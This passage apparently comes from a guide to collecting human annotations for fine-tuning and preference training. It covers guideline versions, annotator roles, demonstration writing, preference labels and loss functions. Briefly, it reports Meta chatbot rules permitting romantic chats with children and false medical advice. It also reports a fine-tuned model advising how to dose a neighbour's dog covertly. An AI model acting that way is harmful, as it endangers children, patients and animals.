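The direct answer now wins. The lead also adds a case with the same two answers, but the user takes a blood thinner. Here the cautious answer wins, because ibuprofen can increase the risk of bleeding and the direct answer doesn't account for that. Annotators can learn more about the boundary from two cases that differ in one detail than from a longer statement of the rule.

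*Writing great instructions*, from Mercor, a company that supplies annotators, recommends numbering every version of the guidelines and recording which one applied to each task. Without version numbers, a developer may train on labels that follow an abandoned rule, or penalise annotators for work that was correct at the time. Mercor also recommends keeping a change log and a shared list of questions and rulings, since new annotators struggle to catch up when the rulings are scattered through a chat channel.

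The Bradley-Terry formula can estimate the damage from mixing versions. Suppose annotators labelled 400 similar pairs under version 1.0, always choosing caution, and 600 under version 1.1, always choosing the direct answer. If the reward model can't tell the two sets apart, it will learn that direct answers win 60% of the time. The corresponding score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is a weak preference where version 1.1 called for a clear one. If each label carries a version number, the developer can easily find the 400 old labels and remove them or have them redone. InstructGPT's two rankings suggest recording each label's purpose too.

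### What a calibration score can show

*EVALALIGN* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually thorough calibration of annotators who were to rate AI-generated images for realism and for how well they matched their prompts. The researchers tested 29 candidates on ten qualities, including attention to detail and tolerance for disturbing images, and chose ten of the candidates. These annotators then completed nine trial rounds on 50 images, with a meeting after each round to explain the standards. In the last round, their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement.

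The researchers did not report a kappa for the first round, so it isn't clear how much the meetings helped. They seem to have used the same 50 images throughout, and annotators may have remembered the verdicts on some of them. A team that repeats a trial until it likes the score is also more likely to stop after a lucky round.

Even a large, genuine rise in agreement would show only that annotators had come to share a convention, which could still be wrong. During the main task, four experts from the research group inspected random samples, apparently of 1,000 images each. At the first inspection, when a quarter of the work was done, 423 images failed. At the second, 112 failed, and at the last two, none did. After nine rounds of calibration, annotators who agreed well with one another still fell short of the experts' standard on about 42% of the first sample. Each image had several ratings,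 and a single error may have been enough to fail it, so the individual ratings were probably better than this figure suggests.

The people who set the standard can also be wrong. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to give false medical information and have romantic conversations with children. The rules, which were more than 200 pages long, told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable. According to BOOM's *Meta AI got away with fake medical advice and racist replies*, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them.

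Annotators who had learned those rules perfectly could have agreed with one another and matched every gold item while producing labels that most people would find appalling. To detect this, a developer needs someone outside the calibrated group to judge the labels. For example, a doctor who has never seen the guidelines could review some of the medical labels.

### Whose judgment the labels represent

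Whether to teach annotators the designers' standard depends on what role the developer wants them to play. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgment. In the evidence role, they tell designers something the designers don't know, either about facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, they represent the public, and their decision gives designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it.

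| Role | Whom to select | How to word the question | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | As error, to correct against the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | As a sign that someone is mistaken; a majority vote may be reasonable |
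| Evidence about opinion | A representative group, or people who know the community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | As information, to keep as a percentage |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | As a dispute to settle by a fair procedure, without removing dissenters |

Coyne criticises OpenAI for asking InstructGPT annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whether they should apply company policy, their own views or the community's. The criticism fits those opening words better than the detailed ranking that followed, which was plainly a policy for annotators to apply.

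Coyne recommends separating the qualities a developer cares about and choosing what role annotators should play in judging each. For the headache question, whether the two medicines are safe together is a factual matter for a pharmacist. How many warnings a good answer should include is partly a matter of company policy, which trained annotators can apply. Separating the qualities costs money, since each role may need different people. Coyne acknowledges that it also leaves open how to combine the results when one answer is more accurate and the other better follows the policy on warnings.

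A small in-house team can provide good evidence about facts if it includes the right experts. Extra annotators help if they are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. If seven annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 87% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 29% of the time. Calibration can also make extra annotators less useful, because people who have learned the same mistaken convention tend to make the same mistakes.

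A small team's judgments are poor evidence of public opinion. If seven out of ten randomly chosen people find an answer offensive, the share in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A random group of ten also has a 60% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 5% of the population. In-house annotators aren't a random group, especially if the developer hired them for agreeing with its researchers.

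In-house teams can at least avoid dismissing the knowledge their annotators do have. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that when researchers don't recognise lived experience as expertise, they more easily mistake informed disagreement for bias. A lead can ask a dissenting annotator to explain their judgement before the others outvote them.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often have no settled opinion and construct one when asked. A larger sample would not solve this problem. In the paper's analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Anyone collecting opinions should therefore check whether people give the same answer twice.

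An ordinary in-house team can't fill the authority role. The developer selects, pays and can overrule its members, so they can't claim to represent the public. Coyne warns that a developer might present such annotators as independent decision-makers and so appear to give up responsibility that it still has. But an in-house team could support a representative panel by testing whether people understand the panel's questions and then applying the panel's decisions to thousands of new cases. The annotators would be extending the panel's judgment rather than the designers'.

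### Whether one expert should set the standard

Someone still has to decide what goes into the guidelines. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* advises teams that build products with language models to appoint a "benevolent dictator", a single expert who listens to others but has the final word. This prevents conflicting labels and long arguments. A pharmacist could settle the headache rule in an afternoon, while a committee might spend a week on a compromise that annotators can't apply.

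According to the same hamel.dev advice, needing five experts to judge one interaction may be a sign that the product is too broad, though organisations working across several fields or cultures may need more than one annotator. A general-purpose assistant is about as broad as a product can be. OpenAI had dozens of people contribute text to the Model Spec, reasoning that nobody can keep every behaviour and its consequences in mind. It found that people could often reach real consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely.

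A single expert's mistakes are also hard to detect. If the expert writes both the guidelines and the gold items, an annotator who correctly disagrees will get a lower score. But consulting many people doesn't guarantee that mistakes will be caught either, as Meta's approved rules show.

For a small team, it is probably best to have one named expert for each subject, who makes the decision and records the reason beside the rule. A second expert can then label a small sample without seeing the first one's labels. If they disagree about a factual question, such as whether two medicines interact, they can consult the evidence. Knowing more pharmacology won't settle a disagreement about how much risk an adult should be free to take, so the people responsible for the model's policy should decide that.

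## Writing example answers for supervised fine-tuning

Once annotators know the guidelines, they can start writing demonstrations. A model trained on demonstrations learns the patterns in them as well as the facts, including unintended patterns. The team therefore has to choose carefully which prompts to answer and which answers to accept.

### Choosing the prompts

Prompts should cover both what people will use the model for and what it currently gets wrong. A random sample of real requests would contain hundreds of similar emails to polish and few unusual requests. *ALMA* (2024), a project on aligning models with few human labels, had the same problem with 100 million model-written prompts. It sorted them into a million clusters of similar prompts, then took one unused prompt from each cluster it selected. An in-house team can sort and sample a few thousand prompts the same way, and use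 the same similarity measure to remove near-duplicates.

A few demonstrations aimed at a known failure can greatly reduce it. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 single-turn demonstrations. In ten live conversations, 15 of its 42 answers failed. After the researchers added 30 multi-turn conversations to the training data, only 1 of 46 failed.

A model can also handle a type of request poorly when few demonstrations cover it. Only 13 of the 1,000 demonstrations dealt with harmful requests, and the model responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious test prompts. It did worst when the malicious intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to quiet it, the model suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

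Human-written prompts still seem to have an advantage over model-written ones. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two in training sets of equal size. In two of the comparisons, the same model wrote all the answers, so only the prompts differed. On a ten-point test marked by an AI judge, models trained on the human prompts scored 6.20 in one comparison and 6.50 in the other, against 5.61 and 5.82 for models trained on the model-written prompts.

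The team should set its test prompts aside before anyone writes answers, and search the training data for near-duplicates of them. Having different people write the training and test sets also helps, but only partly. Zhou and colleagues split into two groups to do this, but acknowledged that the groups had been in contact beforehand and that their shared assumptions were visible in the data.

### One demonstration from request to record

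Imagine that a researcher notices a model guessing when a question leaves out something important. The researcher asks for 200 demonstrations of better behaviour. One prompt is "How long do I roast a chicken for?", with no weight given. An annotator has the current model write a draft:

> Roast the chicken at 190°C for 20 minutes per kilogram, plus 20 minutes. A typical 1.5 kg chicken takes 50 minutes. Let it rest before carving.

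The annotator adds "That depends on the weight. How heavy is your chicken?" to the beginning and submits it. The reviewer sends it back with three comments:

- The time is wrong. Twenty minutes is the traditional figure per pound, which is about 45 minutes per kilogram. After 50 minutes, this chicken could be raw in the middle.
- Ovens vary, so say how to tell when it's done.
- Don't start with a question. Give the rule first, and the user may not need to reply.

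The annotator looks up the figures and rewrites the answer:

> At 190°C, a chicken takes 45 minutes per kilogram plus 20 minutes, so a 1.5 kg chicken takes just under an hour and a half. It's done when the thickest part of the thigh reaches 74°C. If you tell me the weight, I can work out the time.

The final record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Missing information, batch 1 |
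| Prompt | Written by annotator 4 |
| Draft | Written by the current checkpoint |
| Edits | Corrected time, added temperature, moved question to end |
| Facts checked | Time in two cookery books, temperature in official food-safety advice |
| Review | Reviewer 2, accepted on second submission |
| Guidelines | Version 1.1 |
| Use | Training only, no near-duplicate among test prompts |

*Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of edited machine text, describes a real in-house team that worked in much the same way. The team's 25 annotators read each prompt and draft, judged whether the draft was relevant, checked its facts, then edited and proofread it. Two lead editors validated every submission. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of a draft, and annotators could skip drafts that needed no changes or a near-total rewrite.

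Asking annotators to summarise their changes is worthwhile. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one group of vendor annotators wrote feedback on model answers and another edited the answers to follow it. Early on, editors often ignored the feedback and made whatever changes they thought were needed. These bad edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it. The researchers later used the editors' summaries to work out which feedback each edit had addressed.

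A developer that wants more detail can log every change. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) did this with professional writers, who sorted their edits into categories and scored each text before and after editing. They used "Other" for only 10 of 8,035 edits, so a fairly short list of categories can work well.

### Writing from scratch or editing a draft

The evidence is mixed on whether editing a model's draft is faster than writing an answer from scratch. Much of it comes from doctors answering patients' messages, which is similar to writing demonstrations, although the doctors are not annotators. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real use, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts and did not consistently save time, though many felt that the drafts reduced their workload.

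*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking hospital as they sent 919 messages. They started from the draft 58% of the time, but kept more than a tenth of its text in fewer than half of those replies. Replies that kept at least a tenth took 153 seconds, about the same as the 157 seconds for replies written from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing may take longer than writing.

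The quality of the draft probably explains much of this variation. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) notes that good machine translations reduce translators' work, while poor ones can take more effort than translating from scratch. Many of the hospital studies used models that are now old, so a team should time both editing drafts and writing from scratch on a small batch with its own model.

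The chicken draft shows a more serious risk. It reads well and its arithmetic is correct, so an editor concentrating on the missing weight could easily accept the wrong cooking time. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of oversight in a randomised experiment in which 2,784 crowd workers checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the task's rules to recognise.

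Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They missed more errors than the rest but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output.

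Experts are harder to mislead, but wrong advice can still sway them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments. In another 29, good advice led them to correct a mistake, so the advice helped almost as often as it harmed. Time pressure did not make experts follow bad advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

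Fluency also affects how much experts edit a draft. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, gave researchers abstracts to edit for an imaginary conference. When the researchers didn't know who had written the abstracts, they made fewer edits to the AI-written ones, partly because they found those more readable. Reviewers accepted both kinds about equally often, so the light editing was not necessarily careless, though an abstract can persuade a reviewer and still contain errors.

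Reviewing does remove many errors. According to *For the record*, a review of automated clinical notes, clinicians' checks cut the rate of significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. An editor of the chicken draft might correct every sentence and still not think of the temperature. As a quick precaution, the annotator can list what a good answer needs before reading the draft.

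Editing AI drafts also produces less varied text than writing unaided. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote personal texts such as wedding vows, some unaided and some by editing an AI draft. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the results were still closer to AI writing than to that person's unaided writing, and more alike than the unaided texts. Even so, participants generally felt that the edited texts represented them well. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but also made them more alike.

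Some uniformity is useful in demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues deliberately kept the tone of their answers consistent while varying the prompts. But a developer that wants to change how its model writes will struggle to do so by editing that model's drafts, so writing from scratch makes more sense in that case. Editing is the better choice when the draft is nearly right and the facts are easy to check.

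### How many demonstrations a model needs

In 2023, two influential results suggested that a model needs fairly few demonstrations if they are good. The first came from Meta. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and used a much smaller number from vendor annotators. The model improved notably, and they stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. Data from different vendors produced markedly different models, so they could not have judged the data by quantity alone.

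The researchers then compared the annotators' answers with the fine-tuned model's by hand on 180 examples. The model's answers were often competitive, so Meta shifted its annotation effort towards preference labels. This was a quality check rather than a controlled experiment, and the researchers reported no win rate. It was good evidence that more demonstrations of the same kind would add little, but weaker evidence that people couldn't write better ones, because the model had learned from these same annotators.

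The second result was LIMA, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 example answers. The researchers wrote only 200 of these themselves, although LIMA has a reputation for handcrafted data. They selected 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and took 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as DaVinci003's 65% of the time. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

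In further tests on a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues varied the training data and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the data for quality raised the score by about half a point, and more varied prompts also helped, but using up to 16 times as much data from the same source did not. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities before fine-tuning, and that demonstrations mainly teach it which style to use.

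That conclusion is better supported for style than for skill. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of a model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. On the same questions, an AI judge preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time. A preference test like LIMA's could therefore have missed a large gap in ability. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. The study came from Scale AI, which sells training data, but a test with known answers leaves little room for bias in the marking.

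The argument over how many examples are needed resumed with models that reason at length before answering. *LIMO* (2025) again argued for small sets, using 817 examples. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that performance kept improving up to 500,000 examples, and *OpenThoughts* (2025) found enough benefit from scale to build a set of 1.2 million. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) also found that larger sets helped, although they did not enable models to solve the hardest problems. Models wrote the solutions in these large sets, so a developer can now add demonstrations without adding annotators.

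Reinforcement learning may further reduce the need for demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that a small model needed only minimal examples of the right form before reinforcement learning improved its reasoning. The problems had checkable answers, and the researchers only hypothesize about larger models and other subjects.

### What people write now

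Since models can draft most ordinary answers, developers increasingly pay people to write what models can't yet write reliably. An expert might write a difficult prompt, a reference solution and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring other answers. A rubric for the chicken question could require an answer to give a cooking time of about 45 minutes per kilogram plus 20 minutes, explain how to tell when the meat is done, and state any weight it assumes.

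*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in detail at Surge AI, a company that sells such data. One expert writes the prompt, a reference answer and then a rubric of 10 to 40 criteria. A second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. The experts have to judge answers by what the user meant. If someone fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish, a rubric based on the literal request might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

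An AI judge will apply the rubric during training, so the experts test each criterion on that judge. They grade an answer by hand and check that the judge agrees. Then they edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge counted the words "his heart" as a violation. The criterion's author rewrote it to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words.

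The training reward is mainly the share of required criteria that an answer meets. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 prompts with rubrics. The share of criteria it met on new prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside tests rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points.

These gains show that expert-written rubrics work, but rubrics may not need to come from experts. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with AI-written rubrics on 1,000 to 3,000 examples outperformed models trained by other methods on 16,000 to 90,000 examples. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), people supply excellent writing, and software learns a rubric that distinguishes it from the model's own. The researchers acknowledge that such rubrics don't yet fully capture expert quality. If the method improves, annotators may again contribute most by writing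 excellent examples.

People also write tasks for agents, models that carry out jobs with software tools. Mehta and colleagues describe CoreCraft, a simulated company for which experts write the tasks and success criteria. In one task, a search for "Vortex Labs" finds nothing because the database spells it "VortexLabs". Weaker agents accept the empty result, while better ones try another search. Writing a good task like this requires knowing how such work goes wrong in a real office.

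### Tracing a fault back to the demonstrations

When Wang and colleagues trained a model on their annotators' edits, it often returned the draft unchanged, although no annotator had done so. They suspected the cause was the training loss, which counts every token. If an editor changes 30 tokens in a 200-token answer, a model that copies the draft still gets most of the other 170 right. They built a set of comparisons in which a good edit was preferred to either an unchanged copy or a bad edit, so that further training could penalise copying directly.

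The chicken batch could cause a subtler fault. Suppose the newly trained model tells a user that three hours contain 180 minutes, then offers to work out the time if they supply more details. The engineers run the old and new checkpoints on the same prompts and count these offers to confirm that the behavior is new. They then search the demonstrations for similar endings and group the results by request. They find these endings in 170 of the 200 answers to requests with missing information, and almost nowhere else.

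That is a strong clue but not yet proof, so the engineers retrain the model without the batch and keep everything else the same. If the offers disappear, the batch caused them, but the model will probably go back to guessing. A better fix than removing the batch is to delete the offer from answers that are already complete and add complete questions with direct answers. The engineers then retrain the model and check for both faults.

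Searching the data for a phrase won't help when the problem comes from something missing. Touvron and colleagues noticed that the third RLHF version of Llama 2 was worse at writing rhymes than earlier versions. They had trained it only on answers sampled from the version before it. They reported that the problem went away when they brought back the best answers from all the earlier versions, but they gave no figures.

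## Collecting preference labels

Annotators control every word of a demonstration they write, but when they give preference labels, they only choose between two answers the model wrote. The value of a label therefore depends heavily on decisions the engineers have already made, such as which prompts to use, which checkpoint writes the answers, and which options the annotator can select.

### One batch from prompts to training pairs

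Suppose a model too readily accepts its users' mistaken assumptions, and its developer wants a week of preference labels to correct this. The engineers start with the prompts. One is "My cactus is going yellow, so it must need more water. How much should I give it?" About half the prompts contain a mistake like this. In the other half the user is right, because a model trained only on mistaken users might learn to contradict everybody.

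The engineers then choose a checkpoint, usually the latest, and sample two answers from it. The model picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The two answers may be almost identical if the temperature is too low, which leaves the annotator little basis for preferring one, and both may ramble if it is too high. Meta varied the temperature for Llama 2 and also took the two answers from different variants of the model.

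Engineers can also generate more pairs than they need and keep the most informative. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, generated pairs for 100 of each participant's ChatGPT queries. It then used a language model to look for substantial differences between the answers, and kept 15 pairs per person. Filtering saves annotators' time, but the remaining pairs are no longer typical of what the model writes.

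The software puts each pair of answers in random order, hides which checkpoint produced each one, and logs the settings. The annotator sees only the prompt and the two answers, labeled A and B.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how an in-house team labeled the dataset of the same name, a set of 2,205 comparisons in seven languages for testing AI judges. One lead and 15 annotators at Toloka, a data company that helped build the dataset, did the labeling for an average of $25 an hour. Each annotator first completed five training examples, and the lead checked that they had understood the task. For each comparison, they read the prompt and both answers, checked facts where necessary, made their choices, explained them in writing and proofread the result. They could reject a comparison if it required specialist knowledge or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking, and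 they rejected 245 of the original 2,450. The lead reviewed the work in English, French and Spanish, and annotators reviewed one another's work in the other languages.

For the cactus prompt, the finished record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Batch | Mistaken assumptions, week 3 |
| Answer 1 | "You clearly know your plant! Yellowing is a classic sign of thirst. Water it deeply every two days until the green returns." |
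| Answer 2 | "Yellowing more often means too much water than too little. Feel the soil, and if it's damp, stop watering until it has dried out." |
| Source | Checkpoint 8, temperature 1.0, both answers |
| Order on screen | Answer 2 as A, answer 1 as B |
| Choice | A, much better |
| Reason | "Overwatering is the usual cause, so B could kill the plant. A also says how to check." |
| Annotator and time | Annotator 3, 3 minutes 40 seconds |
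| Guidelines | Version 1.1 |
| Training pair | Prompt; chosen: answer 2; rejected: answer 1; strength: 2 of 2 |

Training uses only the last row, and often ignores the strength. The other fields help the team find mistakes. For example, if the software failed to shuffle the answers one afternoon, the engineers can find that afternoon's labels and check whether A won suspiciously often.

### What to ask the annotator

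The simplest alternative to choosing between two answers is rating each one, for example from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, developers usually train on choices and keep any ratings as extra information. Developers can still turn ratings into training pairs by matching the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one, but two answers with the same score give no pair. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) combined the methods by showing two answers together and collecting a score for each. They cited earlier evidence that annotators agree most when they give absolute ratings but can see several answers at once.

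If annotators choose between answers, the developer has to decide whether to allow ties. A forced choice gives a label for every pair, but some of those labels are guesses. Allowing ties avoids those guesses but also lets annotators avoid close decisions. Tie rates vary widely. In PRIMEAPE, annotators called 2.0% of the Hindi pairs a tie on overall quality and 33.5% of the Urdu pairs, although both languages used translations of the same 20 prompts and answers from the same models. The models may have been more evenly matched in Urdu, but 16 people covered seven languages, so one or two annotators' habits could also explain much of the difference.

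For Llama 2, Meta made annotators choose one response but labeled the weakest level of preference "negligibly better / unsure". This seems a good compromise, because the developer can decide later whether to use those labels. The PRIMEAPE team's interface had separate buttons for "Tie" and "I am not sure", which distinguishes cases where the answers are equally good from cases where the annotator can't tell.

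A scale can record the strength of a preference as well as its direction. A five-point scale has two levels on each side of a tie. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, with four levels on each side and no tie. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes less common methods, such as using a slider or asking annotators which of two comparisons was easier to judge.

Finer levels are useful only if people apply them consistently. Ten participants in the memory study judged 75 of their own comparisons again after three days. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had originally called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. With so few repeats, the gap could be due to chance, but Meta's much larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the preferred answer in 80.7% of comparisons labeled "significantly better" but only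 54.7% of those at the weakest level, barely above chance. A strength label therefore seems to partly indicate how reliable the choice is.

Developers can also ask annotators to compare answers on several criteria. PRIMEAPE's annotators judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In 10.2% of comparisons, they preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion, which a single verdict would not show. But they called 94.6% of pairs a tie on safety, and still wrote an average of about 21 words to explain each safety verdict. It would be more efficient to ask about safety only for prompts where the answers are likely to differ in safety.

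Checking specific criteria also affects the overall scores annotators give. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from one group that had just checked answers for a list of errors and another that had not seen the list. The first group's scores were more closely related to the errors, so a checklist can direct attention to problems annotators would otherwise neglect. Annotators in the study also had trouble judging criteria separately. When shown an answer written for a different prompt, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also marked it as less factual, even though its facts had not changed.

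A reviewer can tell from written reasons whether the annotator noticed the important difference between two answers. One PRIMEAPE prompt was a question about the name of Chris Tucker's first film. One answer named "House Party 3", and the other gave "Friday" and then contradicted itself by naming "Panther". The annotator rated the answers equally relevant, natural and safe, but preferred the first for its accuracy and cited a source. A reviewer can verify that reason in seconds instead of researching the question again.

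Finally, the comparison may cover one exchange or a whole conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In "static" tasks, annotators read an existing conversation and judged only the final answers. In interactive tasks, they chatted with the character and judged its answers after every turn. Interactive work can reveal faults that only develop over time, such as a character forgetting its instructions. But annotators are then judging replies to their own opinions. Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, given the risk that they will reward flattery. Splitting the roles makes a live conversation impractical, because the writer has to wait for someone else to choose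 an answer before continuing.

### What training keeps of each label

The standard Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response the annotator preferred, not how strongly. Anthropic reduced its eight-point labels to a simple choice before training. Developers usually drop ties because they have no winner, and the loss doesn't use written reasons. The distinction between criteria is lost unless the developer trains on each separately, as Meta did by building one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. A conversation with a choice at every turn becomes several training examples, each with the earlier turns in its prompt.

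Developers have tried several ways to keep the strength of a preference in training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three common ones. The margin method, from Llama 2, requires a bigger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is strong. The scaled method, from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, multiplies the loss by a weight based on preference strength. Soft labels replace certainty with a target probability, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.75 for "slightly better".

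The following figures show how strongly each method pushes two scores apart when the chosen answer's score is already 1 higher. They use margins of 3 and 1, weights of 3 and 1, and the two probabilities above.

| Method | Push for "significantly better" | Push for "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Soft label | 0.22 | 0.02 |

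With soft labels, training on a "slightly better" pair stops widening the gap at 1.1, so a gap of 1 is almost enough. The other methods never stop widening the gap, although their effect weakens as it grows.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these numbers by intuition. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, spaces its margins equally by default, which assumes that every step up the scale is the same size. Afsharrad and colleagues instead propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It places boundaries along the range of possible score gaps and learns their positions from the labels.

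A five-point scale might have boundaries at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. If answer A's score is 1 higher than answer B's, the chance that a label falls below a boundary b is 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − 1))). Subtracting each result from the next gives about a 27% chance of "A much better", 35% of "A slightly better", 20% of a tie, 14% of "B slightly better" and 5% of "B much better". Training adjusts both the scores and the boundaries to make the annotators' labels more likely. Ties are now useful because they draw the two scores together.

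The researchers trained three small models on two NVIDIA datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. Their preferred version had the best average of the six methods in 7 of the 12 combinations, so its advantage in accuracy is modest. In one detailed test, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for the direction-only method. When it was wrong, it scored the wrong answer higher by an average of 0.5, compared with 3.8 for the direction-only method. A narrower range of scores could explain some of that difference, but a reward model that errs by a small margin should do less damage in reinforcement learning than one that errs by a large margin.

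The method also performed well when the researchers shifted every label by one level, which suggests that it can adjust for a whole team that exaggerates. It may work less well when team members use the scale differently from one another, because it applies one set of boundaries to all of them.

A cruder option is to discard weak preferences. The memory study did so and was left with 291 pairs from 673 clear choices and 148 ties, a heavy loss for a small team. Adding margins raised the average accuracy of Meta's reward model from 62.5% to 63.0%, which suggests that the choice of method matters less than the arguments about it imply.

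### How many labels a team can produce

For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hired 16 crowd workers at $16 an hour after a qualification test. The workers chose the better of two answers or called a tie. These simple comparisons took about 3 minutes each, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds. The PRIMEAPE team, which used five criteria and wrote a reason for each, took an average of 12 minutes.

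Five annotators who each label for 25 hours a week have 7,500 minutes between them, enough for 2,500 simple comparisons at 3 minutes each or 625 detailed ones at 12 minutes. These counts are best treated as upper limits, since the hours leave no room for meetings, reviews or second opinions. If the team collected four labels per simple pair, as Lyu and colleagues did, it would cover 625 pairs in the same week. At the two studies' pay rates, a simple comparison costs $0.80 in wages and a detailed one $5.

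Detailed labels are worth the extra time when the guidelines are new and the lead needs to know why annotators disagree. Once annotators reliably notice the right things, the lead could ask for reasons on perhaps one comparison in ten, which would leave most of the week for simple choices.

### Why collection runs in rounds

A reward model learns from answers that annotators have judged. As the language model changes, it starts to write other kinds of answers, and the reward model has to extrapolate from the earlier judgments to score them. Suppose the batch of prompts with mistaken assumptions stops the model from agreeing too readily, but the new checkpoint adds three paragraphs of warnings to every answer. No annotator has judged answers with this habit, and if the reward model gives them high scores, reinforcement learning will make the habit worse.

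*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model which can't represent human preferences perfectly can only approximate them, and the best approximation for one set of answers differs from the best for another. Even with unlimited labels on the first checkpoint's answers, training may therefore fail to reach the best possible model.

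Developers deal with this by collecting "on-policy" data, a term from reinforcement learning in which the "policy" is the model being trained. Strictly, the data should come from the latest version of that model, but Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely for answers from the current family of models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, gives related advice: developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model in their own training rather than just take the finished model.

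Direct preference optimization has the same difficulty, although it uses no separate reward model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out that developers usually collect its data only once, because human feedback is slow and expensive, and that this fixed data can reinforce undesirable behaviour in the model that wrote the answers. The simplest remedy is to sample a new batch after each update. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise, in which the developer generates one batch from a recent checkpoint before training and mixes it with older data.

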